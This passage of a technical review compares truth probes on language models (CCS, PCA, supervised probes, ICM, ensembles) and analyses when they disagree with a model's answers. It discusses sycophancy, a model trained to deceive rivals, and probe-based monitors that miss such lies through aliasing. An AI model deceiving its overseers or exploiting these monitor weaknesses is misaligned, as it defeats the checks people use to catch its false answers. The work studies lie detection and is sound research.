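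### Counting CCS and PCA as separate votes

If CCS and PCA both contradict a model's answer, that may look like two votes against one. Farquhar and colleagues measured how often the two methods gave the same verdict and compared this with the rate for independent methods of the same accuracy. For accuracies a₁ and a₂, that rate is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

because independent methods agree when both happen to be right or both happen to be wrong. Averaged over ten CCS seeds, actual agreement was higher than this in every comparison.

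When the methods agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, they make more errors together than chance would produce. If each were 80% accurate with independent errors, they would agree on 68% of questions and be wrong on 5.9% of those. If they instead agreed on 90% of questions, they would both be right on 75% and both be wrong on 15%. The second probe would then add very little, because their shared answer would be wrong one time in six, compared with one time in five for either probe alone.

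In a majority vote among the stated answer, CCS and PCA, the two probes determine the result whenever they agree, so at 90% agreement the vote mostly repeats a single unsupervised probe. Treating the pair as one vote would be safer unless labelled examples show that their errors differ.

Farquhar and colleagues also take the high agreement as evidence that the consistency term in CCS has little effect, since PCA has no such term. The agreement rate alone is fairly weak support for this, because any two methods that partly track truth will agree more than independent ones if some questions are harder for both. PCA and CCS also had similar accuracy on ordinary prompts, and both tracked Alice's opinion when it was explicit, which is stronger evidence.

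### What average accuracy can say about a conflict

Most papers that compare probe methods report only each method's average accuracy. An average can't show which questions the methods disagree on, or exactly how often each was right on those. For yes/no questions, though, it does set a minimum. If the better method has error rate e₁ and the worse one e₂, then the better method is right on at least

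e₂ / (e₁ + e₂)

of the disagreement items. The minimum applies when the two never err on the same question. Errors that they share drop out of the disagreements and leave the better method with a larger share of the rest.

The table applies this to results from Burns and colleagues and from *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023). The latter used UnifiedQA, a question-answering model whose encoder processes the prompt and whose decoder produces the answer. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies and assumes that both methods were tested on the same questions.

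| Test | More accurate method | Less accurate method | Disagreements on which the better method was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten datasets, five models | Logistic regression, 83.7% | CCS, 71.2% | At least 64% |
| Ten datasets, five models | CCS, 71.2% | PCA, 70.1% | At least 51% |
| BoolQ, UnifiedQA encoder | PCA, 78.0% | CCS, 52.3% | At least 68% |
| BoolQ, UnifiedQA decoder | CCS, 97.8% | PCA, 87.3% | At least 85% |

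Based on the results of Burns and colleagues, when the supervised probe and CCS disagree, the supervised probe would be right about two-thirds of the time or more, averaged over the datasets. Disagreement between CCS and PCA is much less informative. If they disagreed on 10% of questions, CCS would be right on 55.5% of those.

The two BoolQ rows use the same model and dataset, but PCA was right on most disagreements when the probes used encoder activations, and CCS was right on most when they used decoder activations. On film reviews, the two methods were almost equally accurate in both parts of the network. No general rule about which unsupervised method to trust fits these results. Choosing between them for a new task would take some labelled examples, which could also be used to fit a supervised probe.

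### Context that should not change the verdict

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, compared supervised and unsupervised probes using milder distractions than Alice's opinion. They tested CCS, difference of means, logistic regression, and a variant of CCS that looks for a plane in which the two halves of each pair are mirror images. The models were Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and OLMo-7B, with and without instruction tuning.

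Each test item has a hypothesis, such as "The children are wet", and a premise that may bear on it, such as "Four children are playing in some water". A good probe should rate the hypothesis more likely true with this premise than without it. The difference between the two ratings is the *premise effect*. An unrelated premise, or one made of random characters, should barely change the rating.

Schouten and colleagues express errors as a multiple of the premise effect, so that a probe doesn't look worse merely because its ratings swing more widely. Suppose a probe rates the hypothesis at 0.40 alone and 0.80 after the relevant premise, a premise effect of 0.40. If irrelevant random characters move the rating from 0.40 to 0.50, the error is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25.

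The probes generally responded to relevant premises, but irrelevant context often changed their outputs too. The kind of error depended on the layer, the model and the data. This finding applies to the probes in general, including the supervised ones, so training with labels does not reliably stop a probe from responding to irrelevant text. If such text shifts two probes' outputs by different amounts, it can push one of them across its cut-off and create a disagreement unrelated to the question.

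Misleading context is a harder problem because the right response isn't always clear. In one of the datasets, a premise is that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the question is when New York has its shortest days. If the prompt includes a statement that this premise is incorrect, a probe's output could reflect that statement, which would weaken the support for December. It could also reflect what the model learned in training, in which case the statement should make no difference.

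Schouten and colleagues give each of these expectations its own error score, and a probe that responds to the premise at all cannot score zero on both. In the same example, again with invented numbers, suppose the denied premise moves the probe from 0.40 to 0.70. Judged by the prompt, the probe moved the wrong way by 0.30, an error of 0.75. Judged by what the model learned in training, the probe should have reached 0.80, so the error is only 0.25. Two probes could therefore conflict because one follows the prompt and the other follows the model's training. The second is the better guide for checking a claim about the real world, while the first may be better for a question about a supplied document.

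These scores mostly compare a probe with itself in different contexts, so they measure how steady it is, not whether CCS, difference of means or logistic regression was right when they disagreed on an item. In a further experiment, Schouten and colleagues moved the representation of a premise along a probe's direction, and the position of the hypothesis along that direction changed as well. This suggests that the model itself uses these directions when it combines a premise with a hypothesis, which makes it less likely that the shifts are just a fault in the probes.

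In an earlier test by Burns and colleagues, misleading prompts harmed the model's stated answers more than they harmed CCS. CCS was 83.8% accurate under these prompts, and the model's own answers were 70.9% accurate. By the same calculation as before, CCS was right on at least 64% of the disagreements. Together with the Alice results, this shows that CCS can withstand one kind of misleading text and follow another. Again, only averages are available, so we can't tell whether CCS kept its advantage on the questions where the prompt did the most damage.

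### Labels that predict one another

CCS checks each question separately, by comparing it with its own negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a method that checks the labels for a whole dataset against each other. They call it internal coherence maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of true/false labels D that maximises

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

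P(D) measures how well the language model can predict each label when its prompt contains the other examples and their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as when two different answers to the same arithmetic problem are both labelled true. The constant α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

The search starts with a few random labels, often eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if U rises, and sometimes even if U falls, because accepting some worse changes helps it escape from poor early labels. Wen and colleagues then trained the model on the finished labels and compared its accuracy with that of a CCS probe.

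| Task | ICM | CCS | Training on supplied labels | Disagreements on which ICM was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, answers to questions that invite common mistakes | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% | At least 80% |
| GSM8K, solutions to school arithmetic problems | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% | At least 59% |
| Alpaca, which of two replies is more helpful and harmless | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% | At least 59% |

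The last column again comes from the average accuracies, since Wen and colleagues don't compare the two methods question by question. On TruthfulQA, ICM was clearly right more often when the two disagreed. The averages are less conclusive on GSM8K. If the errors were independent, ICM would have been right on 62% of the disagreements there and CCS on the other 38%.

Wen and colleagues used the labels to choose CCS's best layer and the better of its two directions, which favoured CCS. But ICM had the advantage of training the whole model, which can change far more than fitting one linear probe. CCS's 63% on TruthfulQA was well below what the same model could reach without labels from people, though the results don't show how a linear probe trained on ICM's labels would have done.

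Contradiction checks contributed less to the results than mutual prediction did. Removing them made the results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but they were essential on Alpaca, because without them the search almost always gave every example the same label.

Like other unsupervised methods, ICM finds a concept only if it is salient to the model. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

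ICM's mistakes also don't look random. Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until their accuracy matched ICM's, and models prompted with ICM's labels still did better than models prompted with the corrupted ones. The suggested explanation is that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task, including where that understanding is wrong. If so, ICM would share many errors with the model's stated answers, and agreement between the two would be weaker evidence that an answer is right than if their errors were independent.

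### A professor's opinion against correct arithmetic

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) applied the Alice test to arithmetic. Each prompt contains a GSM8K problem and two solutions, one correct and one incorrect, followed by the claim that the first is more correct than the second. The method has to classify the claim as true or false. The experimenters added one of three features to a randomly chosen solution, so the feature doesn't indicate which solution is correct.

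| Added feature | Change to the prompt | Accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A professor's answer matches one of the solutions | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | One solution has extra full stops, question marks and exclamation marks | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

The model, Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning, had to judge each claim without writing out any reasoning. The methods included CCS, PCA, several ways of prompting, and a supervised probe trained on the much easier task of judging statements that one number is larger than another. This last method, *easy-to-hard* generalisation, suits cases where people can reliably label easy examples but not hard ones.

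Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. The three results fit that explanation, but the paper does not test it with a separate measure of salience.

Overall accuracy doesn't show which problems a probe starts getting wrong. Suppose a probe is 75% accurate on the ordinary prompts and then starts to copy the professor on 40% of problems. Its overall accuracy drops to 65%, but it is right on 85% of the problems where the professor is right and only 45% of those where the professor is wrong. A truth-tracking probe would disagree with it mostly in the second group. Canavan and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so their results show that most methods became less reliable but not which ones were right when they disagreed. Separate figures for right and wrong professors would come much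 closer to showing this, and the experiment already has the labels to calculate them.

A similar problem appeared when nothing was added to the text. The LIAR dataset labels political statements for both factual correctness and political leaning, and in this version the two labels are uncorrelated. Every method matched the leaning labels better than the factual ones when the prompt was about political leaning, and nearly every method still did when the prompt was about factual correctness. A probe can therefore contradict a correct answer about a political claim because it is classifying the claim's political leaning.

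### Ensembles of probes

If the most salient feature is often the wrong one, a large collection of probes might contain some that track truth. Canavan and colleagues tested this by adding up the scores of 128 or 256 probes. Some ensembles used random directions, and others used the leading components from PCA, each of which captures a different source of variation between the halves of the contrast pairs. The ensemble score is

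S(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + w_N s_N(x)

where s_k is the score from probe k and w_k is its weight. They set the weights in two ways.

*Consensus weighting* uses no labels. It adds one probe at a time, with a weight of +1 if the probe agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples and −1 otherwise. These weights are meant to stop probes that point in opposite directions from cancelling out.

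The rule works best if most probes track truth at least weakly. If the ensemble instead tracks the professor, a perfect truth probe would agree with it on about half of the examples, because the professor is right half the time. Chance variation in the sample would then determine whether the truth probe gets +1 or −1, and several truth probes could cancel each other out. Consensus can't correct for a feature that most of the probes share, which is also why PCA's vote adds little to that of CCS.

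*Easy-task weighting* uses labels from the number-comparison task. The weight of each probe is proportional to

exp[(AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1]

with AUROC measured on the easy task. A probe at 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of a probe at 0.6. Even so, many weak probes can outweigh one good one. If one probe in an ensemble of 256 scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0.5, the good probe would have only about 18% of the total weight. The method also depends on the probe that ranks number comparisons well being the one that ranks solutions to word problems well.

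Canavan and colleagues also tried training a single probe on two objectives at once, the CCS loss on the hard task and the supervised loss on the easy one. The combined methods and the ensembles sometimes did better than the standard ones, but none did so reliably. On LIAR, every method except ensembles of PCA probes matched political leaning better than factual correctness. On a set of news-site comments, where the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit and toxicity was the competing feature, the only method that avoided this problem was a form of prompting in which the model repeatedly relabels its own examples.

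Two technical corrections did not help against the professor either. The first, from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, sorts the contrast pairs into clusters and subtracts each cluster's averages to remove features that distinguish one cluster from another. It did not appreciably improve the accuracy of CCS or PCA. The second, rescaling the probes in an ensemble so that their scores varied by the same amount, was meant to keep a few probes with large scores from dominating, but it made the results worse.

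## Disagreement that comes from the probe's seed, prompt or training data

In the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies and the rest gave the right one, even though all of them used the same method, model and data. If a probe contradicts a model's answer but another run of the same method would have agreed with that answer, the contradiction is weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

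A probe's classifications can change between runs because of noise or because some runs pick up a feature other than truth, such as a character's opinion. Noise changes the classification of items close to the cut-off, with no pattern in their content, while such a feature changes the classification of a whole group of items together. Averaging many runs reduces noise, but it doesn't remove the effect of a feature that most of the runs have picked up.

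### Random seeds

The seed matters only for some methods. Regularised logistic regression has a single best solution, so the same data always produce the same probe. CCS starts from random weights and its loss has several local minima, so the starting weights can determine which probe it finds.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) ran CCS with 30 seeds on each of nine datasets, using activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. The table shows accuracy on five of the datasets when the probe reads the answer word. The last column is for an alternative method that needs no random start.

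| Dataset | Worst CCS seed | Median seed | Best seed | Eigenproblem method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| IMDb film reviews | 86% | 87% | 88% | 87% |
| SNLI, inference between sentences | 49% | 86% | 90% | 82% |
| COPA, the likelier cause or effect | 51% | 55% | 68% | 53% |
| RTE, inference from a short text | 46% | 50% | 61% | 50% |

On yes/no questions, the share of items on which two probes disagree is at least the difference between their accuracies and at most the sum of their error rates. Any two probes trained with different seeds therefore disagree on at most about 2% of the city statements. On SNLI, the probes from the best and worst seeds disagree on at least 41% of items.

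Schouten and Bloem traced part of this instability to the two terms of the CCS loss. Removing the confidence term cut accuracy on the city statements from 99% to an average of 70%, with a standard deviation of 14 points across seeds. Removing the consistency term cut it only to 98%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The consistency term alone is easy to satisfy along any direction in which the activations barely vary, because both halves of a pair then get a score near 0.5. Most of these many directions are unrelated to truth. The confidence term pushes CCS towards directions with more variation.

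The alternative method looks for the unit-length direction v that maximises

−Σ (v·x⁺)(v·x⁻)

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the centred activations of the two halves of a pair. A pair adds to the total when its halves fall on opposite sides of zero, and adds more the further out they lie. Standard linear algebra solves this exactly, so the same data always give the same direction. It also gives a ranked list of further directions at right angles to the first, each with a number (an *eigenvalue*) for how strongly it separates the pairs.

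Several eigenvalues of similar size, rather than one much larger than the rest, suggest that the pairs differ in more than one main feature. The eigenvalues were more similar in size on the datasets where CCS varied between seeds, which points to rival features rather than pure noise.

In COPA, whose items offer two possible causes or effects of an event, Schouten and Bloem found that the strongest direction seemed to separate pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones. After "The host served dinner to his guests", for instance, "His guests went hungry" and "His guests were gracious" fell at opposite ends of this direction. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS seed. The sentiment interpretation comes from inspecting the most extreme examples, so it is less secure than the accuracy figures. But it explains why removing the random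 start didn't help on COPA. The new method reliably picked the strongest direction instead of the more accurate second one.

A low loss doesn't identify the right seed either. Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier work that constructed several different probes, all with low CCS loss and high accuracy. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) fitted CCS probes on LLaMA 30B to simple statements and their negations. The probes consistently reached a low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, depending on the run.

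### Seeds that fall into two groups

The Alice experiment shows most clearly that differences between seeds can be structured. Farquhar and colleagues fitted CCS to Chinchilla's activations with 50 seeds. Half of the test texts were about companies.

The probes did fairly well on the other topics and split into two groups only on companies. The experimenters had used only the other topics to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true", so the split wasn't caused by some probes having the wrong sign.

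Average accuracy would hide this split. If the groups were equally large and each followed its feature perfectly, accuracy on company texts would average 50%, the same as if every probe were guessing. But two probes from the same group would agree on every text, while two from opposite groups would disagree on every company text and no others.

A method can also give stable answers while the activations still contain a rival feature. PCA and k-means mostly identified the right topic here, but a plot of the activations showed four clusters, divided by the correct choice and by whether the text was about a company. With a different prompt or model, the company division could be the stronger one. In T5-11B, an older model, CCS was right on only about 60% of texts on other topics, whether or not the prompt mentioned Alice's dislike of capitalism, and did much better on texts about companies.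 Farquhar and colleagues think those probes had mostly learned whether a text was about a company.

### Changing the prompt

The words around a question can change a probe's verdict even when nobody plants a rival opinion. Farquhar and colleagues tried three templates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common mistakes:

- The default template gives the question and a proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is true or false.
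- The "literal" template first gives instructions to interpret each question literally, avoid common myths and decline to comment unless completely certain.
- The "professor" template presents the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith.

With Chinchilla, accuracy was poor under the default template and better under the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. With T5-11B, accuracy stayed near chance under most combinations, and the differences were less regular in its instruction-tuned version.

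Farquhar and colleagues argue that an instruction to read questions literally should not affect a method that detects knowledge. That is a fair objection to choosing whichever template scores best, because the choice requires labels, which an unsupervised method is supposed to do without. But a warning about myths is relevant to a test about myths, and it may change what the model represents, making truth easier to find. Because the experimenters fitted new probes for each template, the results don't show how much of the change came from the activations and how much from the probes.

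Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, separated these two effects using a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, which the model is supposed to report correctly to an ally and flip for a rival. Llama-3.1-8B played the game under 15 different system prompts. Jayabahu fitted a supervised truth probe to the ally trials under one prompt, then tested it unchanged on rival trials under the other 14. For comparison, Jayabahu also fitted a separate probe to the ally trials under each of those 14 prompts.

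On rival trials, the refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while the unchanged probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. In the most extreme case, both probes were right on every held-out ally trial, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986. The model, prompt and trials were identical, so the difference came entirely from the data used to fit the probe. Someone who saw only the refitted probes' scores could wrongly conclude that some prompts reversed the model's representation of truth.

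A fixed probe can fail on a new prompt even when a refitted one works. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on the game with a stated bit to a version where the model had to work the bit out, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in one model. Probes refitted on the new version reached 1.000. Anyone comparing prompts needs both kinds of probe, because the fixed one tests whether the old direction still works and the refitted one tests whether any direction does.

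### Training on a single dataset

Training data can change a probe's classifications more than prompts do. Cho and colleagues trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, then tested them on science questions (SciQ), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and factual claims (FEVER). They also trained probes on three datasets jointly and tested them on one left out. The table gives AUROCs, and the last two columns are averages over the three other datasets.

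| Model | TruthfulQA to TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA to other datasets | Joint training, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.750 | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.877 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |

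Joint training helped all five instruction-tuned models but helped the GPT-2 models only a little. The GPT-2 models are smaller and were not instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show which difference matters.

Some of the poor transfer is probably noise. For Mistral, transfer scores had a standard deviation of about 0.20 across seeds, so 0.394 is not clearly different from chance. The number of dimensions the probe uses also matters. For Qwen2-7B, a probe on all 3,584 numbers in the activation scored 0.50 on SciQ, while one limited to the five dimensions most related to the training labels scored 0.64. The full probe had evidently fitted details of TruthfulQA that didn't carry over. Some of these averages are also lower than the paper's separate results for each dataset, which for Qwen2-1.5B average 0.65 instead of 0.53.

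Probes trained on TruthfulQA failed more systematically on HaluEval, a set of correct and hallucinated answers. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.18 to 0.47, below chance (0.5) for every model, whereas noise should put some models above chance and others below. Reversing the scores of the probe with an AUROC of 0.18 would give 0.82, so that probe responds strongly to something that correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. New probes fitted to HaluEval reached about 0.99.

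Cho and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the directions learned from TruthfulQA and HaluEval, which had a cosine similarity of only 0.08 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). But a cosine near zero is not by itself a reason to expect scores as low as 0.18, and ordinary cosine similarity is a poor indicator of whether two probes agree.

### Why similar directions can disagree

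Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared probes using a version of cosine that takes account of how activations vary. For probe directions a and b, it is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose activations have two dimensions, one with a variance of 100 and the other with a variance of 0.01. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. Their scores nevertheless have a correlation of 0.9998, because almost all the variation lies along the first dimension. Two probes can therefore have very different weights and give almost the same verdicts, and probes with similar weights can disagree.

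Across pairs of datasets, the adjusted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The 98% is less surprising than it looks, because the probe fitted to the new dataset ranks its items almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with it will also rank them well. Calculating the adjusted cosine also requires labels from the new dataset, which makes it more useful for explaining a failure to transfer than for predicting one.

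In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. These were truths by definition, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and judgments of which behaviour is ethical. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying:

- In the sycophancy test, the model answered a science question, then saw it again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred another answer. A switch to the expert's answer counted as a lie.
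- In the expectation test, the prompt asked for the statements of a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as the lies, because they went against what the user expected.

The labels in the expectation test therefore reverse the usual meaning of true and false. A probe trained on them scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. That score partly reflects how the experimenters defined a lie, not just a failure to recognise facts.

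A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general truth directions and directions specific to one domain. They repeatedly fitted a probe to all domains and removed its direction from the activations. After removing the general directions, they could still find directions that worked in one domain and were near chance elsewhere. A probe trained on one domain can mix the two kinds, so two such probes may agree on ordinary facts but classify a sycophantic answer differently.

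A model's later training can also affect how well its probes transfer. Probes trained on four of the truth types (all but the ethical one) scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann found early evidence that probes might depend on the form of their training data. They trained supervised probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They used three late layers of LLaMA 30B and two sets of negated statements, and accuracy was worse than chance in five of the six cases. When they added one of the negated sets to the training data, the probes still did poorly on the other.

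Many properties match truth on a typical training set. A probe could track "true and not negated", "commonly believed" or "found in textbooks", and we couldn't tell which from its test accuracy. More labelled examples of the same kind don't solve this problem.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure more to the model than to the probe. They trained four types of supervised probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements of the same facts.

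| Model | Topics on which the probes beat chance |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

More capable models did better, and from the chat version of Llama-2-13B onwards the four types of probe performed about equally well. But "beat chance" here means an AUROC above 0.5, which is a very weak standard. If each topic were a coin toss, a model would beat chance on at least four of the six topics 34% of the time. It would fail on all six only 1.6% of the time, so the result for Llama-2-7B looks more like a consistent reversal than noise.

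The choice of layer could explain part of the conflict with Levinstein and Herrmann. Poulis and colleagues found a direction that worked for both affirmative and negated statements only in the middle layers, while Levinstein and Herrmann used layers near the end. Bao and colleagues chose layers where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. Two probes that score equally well on affirmative statements may still disagree on negated ones.

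### When truth and the expected answer are the same

In Jayabahu's game, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are identical on every ally trial. A probe fitted only to those trials can't separate the two, the same problem that Mallen and colleagues faced. Jayabahu calls it *perfect aliasing*. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so for any probe

AUROC(expected answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

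A small example shows how a probe trained only on ally trials can give the wrong verdict on rival trials. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is +1 or −1 according to the true bit, and the second is +3 or −3 according to the expected answer. When the true bit is 1, an ally trial gives (1, 3) and a rival trial gives (1, −3). The smallest weights that give the ally trial the right score of 1 are (0.1, 0.3). On the rival trial, they give 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is the wrong verdict. The probe relies mostly on the second number because it is larger in magnitude. Weights of (1, 0) would work for both trials, but they fit the ally data no better than (0.1, 0.3).

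Jayabahu found this kind of reversal in Gemma-2-9B after training it with rewards for deceiving rivals. The model answered falsely on every rival trial in the test. At the last layer, a truth probe fitted to ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, while a probe fitted to both kinds of trial reached 1.000. An error flag based on the first probe would miss most of the model's false answers because that probe agrees with them, whereas the second probe would disagree with them.

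The comparison is limited because the second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled cases of deception, which a real monitor may not have. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have read a copy of it. When Gemma had to work the bit out, a probe fitted to both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then reached 1.000, which makes simple copying less likely there. Probes fitted to ally trials did not reverse in two other models, where they scored 0.815 and 0.969. Those models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit.

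The reversed result was also stable across three separately trained versions of Gemma, where the AUROC of 0.006 had a standard deviation of only 0.005. Consistency between runs therefore does not by itself show that a probe is good.

### Telling noise from a rival feature

A practical check is to refit the probe many times on random resamples of its training questions, keeping versions of the same question together, and record how each refitted probe classifies a fixed test set. CCS also needs several seeds for each resample.

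Counting the verdicts on each item shows whether a probe's disagreement with the stated answer is stable. If 20 refits of the probe all contradict the answer, the disagreement is stable, whereas a ten-ten split means it isn't. But the count doesn't show whether an even split comes from noise or from two groups of probes, as with Alice. To find out, the experimenter has to compare the refits with one another.

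Suppose ten refits split five to five on each of 100 items. If the verdicts are independent noise, any two refits will agree on about 44 of the items. If the refits form two groups that follow different features, two from the same group will agree on nearly all 100, and two from opposite groups on almost none. Real noise won't be fully independent, because items near the cut-off tend to change verdict together when the cut-off shifts, so it helps to look at what the changing items have in common. If they are all about companies, or all negated, a shifting cut-off is a poor explanation.

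The same refits make comparisons between two methods, or between a probe and the stated answer, more informative. Items on which nearly all refits disagree with the answer can go in one group and unstable items, on which the refits differ from each other, in another, with a separate error rate for each. If disagreement predicts errors only in the first group, pooling the two groups weakened the measured link between disagreement and error. Most of the experiments described so far report accuracy or AUROC for each run but not these two rates, so the size of this effect is unknown.

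Resampling cannot detect perfect aliasing. In the two-number example, every resample of ally trials gives the same weights and the same wrong verdict on rival trials. To detect the aliasing, the experimenter has to change the contents of the training set, for instance by adding rival trials, negated statements or another dataset. A verdict that stays the same after these changes is better evidence than one that stays the same across a hundred resamples of one dataset.

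Wang, Ku and colleagues proposed Gaussian process probes in 2023 as a formal way to attach uncertainty to what a probe reports. A Gaussian process describes a whole range of classifiers that fit the labelled examples, weighted by how plausible each one is, instead of choosing one. In the simplest linear case, the weights have an average m and a covariance matrix S after fitting. The score for an activation h then has

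mean = m·h and variance = hᵀSh

A mean near the cut-off with a small variance suggests that the item is borderline for this probe. A large variance means the training examples don't determine the item's score.

This can reveal a problem that resampling misses. Suppose both weights in the two-number example start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the probe is then trained on many ally trials. Its score for an ally trial becomes 1 with almost no uncertainty. For the rival trial, the score is −0.8 with a standard deviation of 1.9. The score still favors the wrong answer, but the large uncertainty shows that the ally trials were not enough to determine it. This warning appears only if the new items differ from the training data in a way that shows up in the activations. If the training labels contain a systematic error, the probe can learn that error and give wrong scores with little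 uncertainty.

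## Misconceptions and other falsehoods a model has adopted

Entropy and repeated sampling miss many of a model's confident errors, and common misconceptions are a likely source of them. Popular myths appear many times in training text, so a model may give a myth high probability when asked about it. A probe that still scored the myth as false would be most useful on these questions.

### Questions that invite a false answer

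In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans present 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. They tested the first batch on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded most of the ones it got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on a model. The questions fall into 38 categories, and the largest, Misconceptions, has 100 questions. People answered 94% of the questions truthfully, and the best model of the time answered 58% truthfully.

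Larger models often did worse than smaller ones. Lin and colleagues considered two explanations. Larger models may repeat more human falsehoods because they fit their training text more closely, or the questions may exploit some other weakness of large models.

The filtering affects any comparison of truth signals. If two signals are equally accurate overall but make different errors, the second will look much better on questions chosen because the first fails. The filter used GPT-3, not the models in later studies, but models trained on similar text share many errors. The 380 unfiltered questions offer a partial check. If a probe led only on the filtered questions, its lead would be partly due to the selection.

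### Output signals fail on myths and work elsewhere

Cho and colleagues gave models a TruthfulQA question followed by one of the dataset's reference answers. They measured how well each signal ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, and the table shows the AUROCs. Each supervised probe was tested only on questions left out of its training.

| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | CCS | Supervised probe |
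|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The output-based signals ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, CCS from 0.54 to 0.85, and the supervised probe from 0.80 to 0.94. Sampling several answers helped little because the samples mostly agreed, whether they were right or wrong. Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones.

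A faulty implementation of P(True) could produce the same pattern. To check for this, Cho and colleagues ran P(True) on Qwen2-7B with the same prompt template on three more datasets: SciQ, FEVER and CommonsenseQA. They compared it with a probe, fitted separately to each dataset, that classifies each answer by its distance to the two class means. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores.

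| Dataset | P(True) | Probe | Pairs ordered differently, at least | Pairs ordered differently, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.477 | 0.929 | 45% | 59% |
| SciQ | 0.952 | 0.967 | 2% | 8% |
| FEVER | 0.931 | 0.963 | 3% | 11% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 | 1% | 16% |

P(True) ranks answers about as well as the probe on the three standard datasets, and slightly better on CommonsenseQA. The gap is large only on TruthfulQA, and recentring P(True) would not close it because AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off.

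The two tables give different P(True) scores for the same model on TruthfulQA, 0.64 in the comparison of methods and 0.477 in the comparison across datasets. Cho and colleagues do not explain the difference. The probe leads by at least 0.30 with either figure, so the main result does not depend on which is right.

With 500 examples, the lower figure, 0.477, is within sampling error of 0.5, although Cho and colleagues take it as a sign that the model's confidence tends to be higher for false answers than for true ones on these questions. A model that rated nearly every myth above the truth would score far below 0.5. A score near 0.5 could mean that the model rates the myth higher on about half of the questions and the truth higher on the rest, or that it rates the two about equally on most.

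### Whether the same items disagree

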